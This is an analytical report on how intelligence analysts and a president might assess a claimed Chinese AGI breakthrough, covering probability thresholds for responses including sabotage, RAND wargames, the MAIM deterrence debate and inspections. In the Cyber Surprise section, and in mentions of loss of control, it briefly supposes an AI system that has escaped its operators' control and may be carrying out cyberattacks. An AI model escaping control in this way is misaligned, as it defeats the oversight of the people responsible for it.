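> We judge it very unlikely (about 12%) that Laboratory H has a system that can do most of its research engineering unsupervised and that no known American system could match on 15 January 2027. Steady progress to near parity is the most likely explanation (45%), followed by exaggeration or error (18%), copying (15%) and a strong but narrow system (10%). In October we saw almost no chance (2%) of a breakthrough. Our confidence in this judgement is low. Satellite images show a large new data centre, but nobody outside the laboratory has tested the system. Our only human source heard about the system from a colleague, has no record with us and has asked for money. We assume that the laboratory uses the data centre for its own research.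 If it rents the chips to customers, the chance of a breakthrough is about 4%. Analysts at the Department of Energy dissent and consider a breakthrough unlikely (about 30%), because the laboratory withdrew two papers that a conference had already accepted. Records of the system solving new problems in the laboratory's internal tests could raise the probability above 50%. Proof that the laboratory stopped publishing because of an unrelated military contract would lower it to about 6%.

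The first paragraph specifies a laboratory, an ability and a date, and avoids the term AGI, so that the claim can be tested. Listing all five explanations guards against believing whichever one the question mentions, as people tend to do. ODNI also requires analysts to say when a judgement has changed. Here the probability has risen from 2% to 12%, based on likelihood ratios of 3 for the data centre, 2 for the laboratory's silence and only 1.1 for the untested source.

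The confidence statement is separate and includes reasons. Unlike the senseless combinations, it makes sense for the analysts to be 88% sure that there is no breakthrough yet have low confidence, because the 88% rests mostly on how rare such breakthroughs are, and the evidence about this laboratory is poor. With the same evidence, an analyst who started with a 5% probability of a breakthrough instead of 2% would reach 26% instead of 12%. The president should expect the figure to change a lot as better evidence arrives.

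The main assumption appears with its consequence, so the reader can see how much depends on that assumption. Rental contracts or customer records could help check it.

The Energy Department's analysts dissent on one piece of evidence, the laboratory's silence. They think it deserves a likelihood ratio of about 6 instead of 2, because a laboratory that only wanted to publish less would have had little reason to withdraw finished papers. Collectors can investigate this by finding out who ordered the withdrawal and when.

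The last paragraph describes what collectors should look for. A test record would raise the probability above 50% only if it were about seven and a half times as likely with a breakthrough as without one. A genuine record of new problems solved under controlled conditions might meet that standard. The military contract would be worth finding too, since it could also explain why the laboratory withdrew its papers.

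## How much proof each response needs

In the specimen judgement, analysts gave Laboratory H a 12% chance of having made a breakthrough. The president, rather than the analysts, has to decide how probable a breakthrough must be before a given response is worth its risks. A 12% chance is more than enough to justify sending a satellite over the laboratory again, but far too little to justify attacking it.

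### Deriving the threshold

A response can go wrong in two ways. If the government acts and the claim is false, it pays the cost of a false alarm. If it holds back and the claim is true, it pays the cost of a missed warning, meaning the harm that acting would have prevented. When the probability of the claim is *p*, holding back has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a missed warning, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Acting is the better choice when the first figure is larger, which happens when

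**p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed warning)**

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they can be in any unit. The ratios in this table are illustrative.

| Response | False alarm : missed warning | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more intelligence | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| Repair weaknesses in government networks | 1 : 19 | 5% |
| Give American laboratories emergency access to power and chips | 1 : 3 | 25% |
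| Sabotage the Chinese project | 4 : 1 | 80% |

At 12%, the president should order only the first two responses. At 33%, the figure in the original worked example, the third also becomes reasonable.

A rough estimate is good enough for a decision if its whole range falls on one side of that decision's threshold. Doubling or halving the ratios in the worked example gave a range from 6% to 80%. Every value in that range justifies more collection and network repairs, and none is above the threshold for sabotage. Better evidence would affect only the decision about emergency help for American laboratories, so analysts who are short of time should work on whatever could move the estimate across the 25% threshold for that help.

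The probability has to be for the same claim as the harms being weighed. If the feared harm comes from a usable and lasting Chinese lead, the president needs the probability that all five parts of the claim are true, not just the first.

### Why the costs are disputed

For sabotage, a false alarm does four times as much harm as a missed warning, even though the missed warning could mean a rival with AGI. This is because an attack does harm even if the system is real, and it may not work. Suppose an attack would do 80 units of harm through retaliation and the risk of war, whether or not the system exists. Suppose also that a Chinese lead in AGI would do 200 units of harm, and that the attack has a 50% chance of preventing it. If the claim is false, attacking does 80 units of harm. If it is true, attacking prevents 100 units on average but still does 80, so the government is only 20 units worse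 off by holding back. The ratio of the two losses is 80 to 20, or 4 to 1.

This gives a simpler formula for sabotage:

**threshold = cost of the attack / (harm from the Chinese lead × chance that the attack prevents it)**

The harm is the most disputed part, because it depends on whether the first country with AGI gains a lasting advantage. In this example, a lasting Chinese advantage would do 1,000 units of harm and a temporary one would do 100. The next table shows how the threshold changes with how likely an adviser thinks the advantage is to last.

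| Chance that the advantage lasts | Expected harm | Threshold for sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 145 | Never justified |
| 11% | about 200 | 80% |
| 25% | 325 | 49% |
| 50% | 550 | 29% |
| 90% | 910 | 18% |

Two advisers could therefore accept the same 33% estimate and give opposite advice. One who sees a 50% chance of a lasting advantage would support sabotage, and one who sees a 25% chance would oppose it. More intelligence about the laboratory might not settle their disagreement, which is about what AGI would do for its owner.

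CNAS gives some reasons to doubt that the advantage would be automatic. It describes five ways AGI could affect the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the system, and the political effects of the other four. Growth takes time, and a loss of control could hurt China as much as the United States. But *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a country with automated AI research might leap from a lead of a few months to superintelligence, and could then undermine nuclear deterrence. Nobody has observed either outcome, so the most important number in the calculation has the least evidence.

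The government can reduce some of these harms before a crisis. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. In the example, if defences reduced the harm of a Chinese lead from 200 units to 150, sabotage would be unjustified even if the claim were certainly true, because the attack would prevent 75 units of harm and cause 80. Such defences would also be useful if the report was false. However, they may not reduce the harm by much if whoever gets AGI first really can overwhelm everybody else.

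Some costs are hard to express as a ratio because they have no common unit, such as deaths in a war and a loss of influence. A president may also refuse to start a war on the basis of a probability at all. Writing down the ratio is still useful, if only because an adviser who wants to attack at a probability of 30% then has to defend the assumptions about harm behind that threshold.

### Two Moonshots

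The research organisation RAND has tested how people make such decisions in short crisis exercises called Infinite Potential. Rich Girven, a member of the team, counts 52 sessions of about two hours across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 13 players a session.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. A simulated National Security Advisor led the discussion, and the players had to recommend a course of action to the president. In the first turn, they learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claimed to have crossed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for direct government support.

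The intelligence in the first turn was about a decision, so it was evidence of intention. But players found that the 12-month timetable contained a technical claim, and they had to judge whether it was believable. Analysts can partly judge this using the evidence described earlier. New data centres usually take a year or more to build, so the programme would have to use existing sites or ones already under construction. Analysts could check whether any companies had lost access to their chips. If none had, they could reasonably doubt the date even if the party's decision was genuine.

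Players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Players who expected a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses, some of which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. They were also more willing to accept measures that could make a crisis with China less stable. Players who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

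The players' recommendations also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how each of them defined AGI. A player who pictured a very good office assistant could wait for better intelligence, while one who pictured a machine that would soon redesign itself could not. If an intelligence report had used the term without defining it, each player could have assumed a different deadline.

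The exercise can't show what a real cabinet would do, because it was run only six times, with players who had nothing at stake and about two hours. Girven describes its purpose as preparation rather than prediction. It is better evidence of which questions officials would ask. Players who saw the same report disagreed mainly about whether the advantage would last, which is consistent with the table above.

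### Cyber Surprise

RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario starts from evidence of a working system rather than of a plan. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article about the results in the newsletter Faster, Please!, RAND ran the scenario in six sessions in 2025. RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior national security officials played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in emergencies.

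American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which can analyse, write and repair software. As it comes into use, American agencies start losing their long-standing access to Chinese networks, because someone is repairing the weaknesses they relied on at unprecedented speed. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. Taiwan suffers severe disruption shortly before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but doesn't prove that it is responsible.

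The lost access is strong evidence of a real capability, since American agencies can measure for themselves how fast the weaknesses disappear. It is much weaker evidence of who carried out the attacks. The players considered whether the attacker was the Chinese state, an AI system that had escaped its operators' control, or a third party taking advantage of the confusion. A later report on loss of control in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series drew on 26 games in five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise.

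Players said they lacked reliable intelligence on what the Chinese system could do and on how far comparable American models had progressed. The second gap would be much easier to fill, because Washington can ask American companies to test their unreleased models on the same repair work. If an American model could find and fix the same weaknesses just as fast, the president would know that LING MAO had not put China ahead.

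Despite these gaps, many players favoured aggressive measures, such as sabotaging the system or using the remaining access before it disappeared. Some suggested stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". In most of the cases above, a president whose evidence falls below the threshold can collect more and decide later. But if the means of attack will be gone in a week, waiting means giving up the option.

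The argument justifies less than it seems to, because a disappearing option makes the decision urgent without making the claim more probable or retaliation less likely. If sabotage requires 80% confidence in the claim and the probability is 50%, letting the option expire is still the better choice. The urgency can also come from the scenario's design, since RAND chose to have the access vanish within days.

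Players repeatedly asked for plans written before such a crisis, covering the protection of infrastructure, economic disruption and work with allies. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) similarly urged Congress to make sure the government has plans ready in case China gets ahead by surprise. Those plans could include the probability threshold for each response. An official who has written down before a crisis that sabotage needs an 80% probability will find it harder to settle for 40% during one, or will at least have to explain what has changed.

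### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

One proposal would make sabotage a standing threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence. Each would threaten to disable the other's project before it succeeds, using cyberattacks and, if necessary, missiles. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which the United States and the Soviet Union each held back from nuclear war because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, a state would attack to stop a rival from succeeding rather than to retaliate.

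Game theory gives some support to the idea that rivals would drift towards sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the competition as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Suppose each country gets 3 points if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Sabotage earns one extra point whatever the other side does, so both choose it and get 2 instead of 3. Root finds that powerful new weapons, repeated play and the chance of a first strike each make the competition worse, while shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control could make cooperation possible. But these results depend on the payoffs, and a government that thinks an attack would start a war would not score sabotage higher.

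A MAIM threat also requires each side to see how close the other has come. AI Frontiers sets out four reasons to think that they can't:

- The things that are easiest to observe are computing power, chips and data centres, and none of them measures progress reliably. A new algorithm could matter more and leave no trace from above.
- Progress may come in bursts, so that a rival has its breakthrough before anyone has understood the warning signs.
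- Many laboratories in many places would need watching at once.
- Watching requires espionage, which a rival can't easily distinguish from theft or from preparation for an attack.

In the article's example of a false alarm, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes this for a sprint to superintelligence and attacks. In its example of the opposite error, American spies miss a new model design, and China reaches superintelligence unopposed.

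An alarm from the better search described earlier raised the probability of a project only to 57%. If a government attacked after every such alarm, 43% of its attacks would target projects that did not exist. It would also miss the 40% of real projects that the search does not detect. If it instead waited for a probability of 80%, it would never attack on that alarm alone, and a rival who knew this would have less to fear from the threat.

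Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would spy on each other and consider sabotage even without MAIM, which would at least add agreed warnings, inspections and escalating responses that start with minor disruption. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

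This comparison overlooks an important difference in visibility. Everyone would notice if a cyberattack shut down the American power grid, so the United States could keep its threshold vague and still know when someone had crossed it. But outsiders might not see a laboratory hand its research over to AI. A state that threatens to respond may be able to leave its threshold vague, but it still has to detect the event.

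The reply is more persuasive on what the trigger should be. Hendrycks and Khoja call "AGI" a vacuous threshold and propose fully autonomous AI research instead, in which a huge fleet of AI systems builds the next generation. By their standard, a report that China had AGI would not justify sabotage until someone established that AI systems were doing this research. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence. Others, including the analyst David Abecassis, think it might take days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Even the slower pace would give outsiders time to respond only if they could tell autonomous research from research that people still direct, and the two could look the same for months.

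Beijing could use the same trigger to claim a right to sabotage an American laboratory. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most leading AI companies are planning for automated research, and the companies they quote are American.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND also object that the threat may not deter anyone, because a country that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would in an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined rival would have to spend money protecting its sites and might choose less dangerous methods. That would slow the rival down, which is a more modest aim than deterrence.

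The AI Frontiers criticism calls for tracking more indicators and setting clear thresholds before anyone relies on MAIM, rather than rejecting it. Hendrycks is editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, which published both the criticism and the reply. On the evidence available to an outside observer in 2026, the criticism is stronger than the reply in the case of a Chinese breakthrough, because the threat would depend on current visibility and the reply describes how visibility might improve.

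### The CNAS recommendations

In August 2026, CNAS made nine recommendations for what Washington should do if AGI were coming, without trying to judge whether it was. It also concluded that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the central goal of Chinese AI, and might never be.

Most of the nine responses need no evidence of a Chinese breakthrough, because they would be worth doing anyway. The government should balance short-term and long-term bets on AI, create diplomatic channels with allies and China, and track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems. It should limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure, offer other countries AI that is compatible with democracy and respects their choices, and soften the effects of AGI on society. Keeping American technology and resources from helping Chinese AI is mostly existing policy, though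 it has costs for American exporters.

Two recommendations would be harder to carry out safely. One is to hold an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The other is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

The case for the exercise is that officials who have never discussed intervention will improvise, as the players in Cyber Surprise had to. It might also show that the available options would not work, which would be a good reason to drop them. But an exercise on stopping China could leak, and Chinese analysts might reasonably take it for planning. If AGI sometimes can't be turned into power, as CNAS believes, a Chinese lead would do less harm, so an attack would require more proof.

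Preparing to steal a Chinese system has a lower threshold than sabotage, since theft leaves the original working and testing the copy could show what the system can do. A copy that CAISI could test would be worth more than all the indirect evidence. But theft requires hidden access to the laboratory's network, and the Americans could use the same access to destroy the files. Chinese security officers who found it would have no good way to tell whether the Americans meant to copy the files or destroy them. Beijing might therefore see the start of an attack in an operation that Washington regards as collecting evidence, with a threshold of a few per cent.

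Tracking performance thresholds would be easy enough for the models that Chinese companies release, but least complete for the unreleased ones, which matter most.

### The German bomb

The fear of a German atomic bomb shows how far a mistaken estimate can spread. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Germany had some of the world's best physicists and stopped selling ore from the uranium mines it controlled in occupied Czechoslovakia. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and mentioning the halt in sales. These signs were all real, but each was also consistent with a small research programme.

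In 1942, German officials decided against an industrial effort to build an atomic bomb, and their scientists continued with modest experiments on reactors. American leaders didn't know this, and they spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, which many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany was ahead.

In late 1943, the Manhattan Project's commander, General Groves, set up the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies to find out what Germany had achieved. In Strasbourg in November 1944, they found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading member of the German programme, which showed that his colleagues did not even have a working reactor. The following April, in a cave at Haigerloch in south-west Germany, the team found Germany's last experimental reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction.

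By then people had died in attempts to stop the German programme. Its reactor experiments needed heavy water from a plant at Vemork in Norway. In November 1942, a British glider raid on the plant failed. Both gliders and one towing aircraft crashed, and the Germans executed the survivors, so all 41 men aboard died. Norwegian saboteurs damaged the plant in February 1943, and no one died. American bombers attacked it that November and killed about 20 Norwegian civilians. In February 1944, saboteurs sank a ferry carrying some of the remaining heavy water, killing 18 people.

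These decisions were more reasonable than the outcome suggests. People died because of a false alarm, but a German bomb might have destroyed a city. Germany and the Allies were also already at war, so a raid on Vemork could not start one. An attack on a Chinese data centre in peacetime would do far more harm if the alarm were false, so it would need far more proof than the raids did.

The Allies also took smaller precautions. Before the Normandy landings in June 1944, the US Army equipped some units with radiation detectors in case the Germans had spread radioactive material on the beaches. This was worth doing even if the probability was only 1 or 2%. In December 1944, American intelligence sent Moe Berg, a former baseball player, to a lecture in Zurich by Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known nuclear physicist. According to later accounts, Berg carried a pistol and had orders to shoot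 Heisenberg if he said anything to suggest that a German bomb was close. Berg heard nothing of the kind and did not shoot. His orders set a rough threshold, but he had to judge whether Heisenberg's remarks met it while listening to a technical lecture in German.

The Manhattan Project carried on after Strasbourg, when the evidence for a German bomb had largely gone, and the United States used its bombs against Japan. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left Los Alamos because Germany was no longer a threat. Meanwhile the American project had become the best argument for a Soviet one, as Flyorov's letter to Stalin shows. The mistaken estimate about Germany thus helped to produce the Soviet bomb. A government that sets a threshold for starting an emergency AI programme could also decide in advance what evidence would end it.

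### How Beijing might read American preparations

Chinese analysts face the same problem when they interpret American actions. Suppose Washington responds to the report about Laboratory H by moving American AI researchers to guarded sites, taking control of some chips, and searching Chinese networks more aggressively. American officials would see these steps as precautions against a Chinese breakthrough, but analysts in Beijing could read them as signs of an American breakthrough, preparations for sabotage, or both.

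In RAND's podcast interview *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger said that competition over AGI invites misunderstanding because expectations about the future drive it, and he warned of "self-induced fears" about its consequences. AI Frontiers describes the worst case, in which each side thinks the other might attack if it suspects a breakthrough, and so has a reason to attack before that suspicion forms. RAND has designed another game, Breakwater, to study when this would happen. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the game examines how beliefs about the pace of AI affect each side's willingness to take risks.

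Washington's official use of "super intelligence" for ordinary AI could make a misreading more likely. A Chinese analyst who didn't know about the September order on terminology might conclude that the United States had a superintelligence project.

The reaction could then distort the evidence American analysts rely on. In the worked example, the laboratory's silence had a ratio of 2. If news of American preparations frightened Chinese laboratories into secrecy, the chance of silence might rise to 55% with a breakthrough and 45% without one, and the ratio would fall to 1.2. The final probability would then be 23% instead of 33%. Analysts who didn't make this correction would mistake an effect of their own government's alarm for new evidence of a breakthrough. To make it, they need to know what their government has done that Beijing could have seen, and when, but agencies planning secret operations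 do not readily share that information.

### What talks and inspections could add

The two governments have begun to build channels that might reduce such errors. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, as CNAS notes, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In September, according to Axios, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on advanced AI. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. As announced, these arrangements are for exchanging information and give American analysts no right to enter a Chinese laboratory or test an unreleased model.

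A statement through such a channel is weak evidence by itself. If Beijing would deny a breakthrough 95% of the time when there was one and 99% of the time when there was not, a denial would lower the 12% probability for Laboratory H only to 11.6%. Information offered with the denial could be more useful. Chinese officials might explain that the laboratory had stopped publishing because of a military contract, and American analysts could then look for the contract. In a crisis like Cyber Surprise, Beijing could hand over records of what its system had done, though American experts would need a way to check that the records were complete.

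The channel could also reduce the harm done by a wrong assessment. A president who can ask about an incident within an hour has an option between doing nothing and retaliating. Asking is useful even if neither side believes everything the other says, because a speaker whose answer can be checked later has some reason not to lie.

Inspections would be much better evidence. Suppose inspectors would detect the system at Laboratory H 80% of the time if it existed, and wrongly report one 2% of the time if it didn't. An inspection that found nothing would lower the probability that it exists from 12% to about 2.7%, below the 5% threshold for repairing networks in the earlier table. If the laboratory could keep half of such systems at sites the inspectors never saw, the same result would lower the probability only to about 8%. An agreement would therefore have to cover undeclared sites, where nuclear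 inspectors had the most trouble, as well as known ones.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking where chips are located and using AI to help inspect data centres. AI Frontiers objects that some of the AI tools do not exist yet and might arrive only after the dangerous stage of development has passed. Political obstacles may be larger. Beijing would expect to inspect American laboratories in return, and the companies that own them would worry about their secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to accept inspections only under threat, while in Root's model fear of shared dangers could be enough. Until states accept inspections, Washington can use the channel to ask Beijing questions, but American analysts must check the answers themselves.
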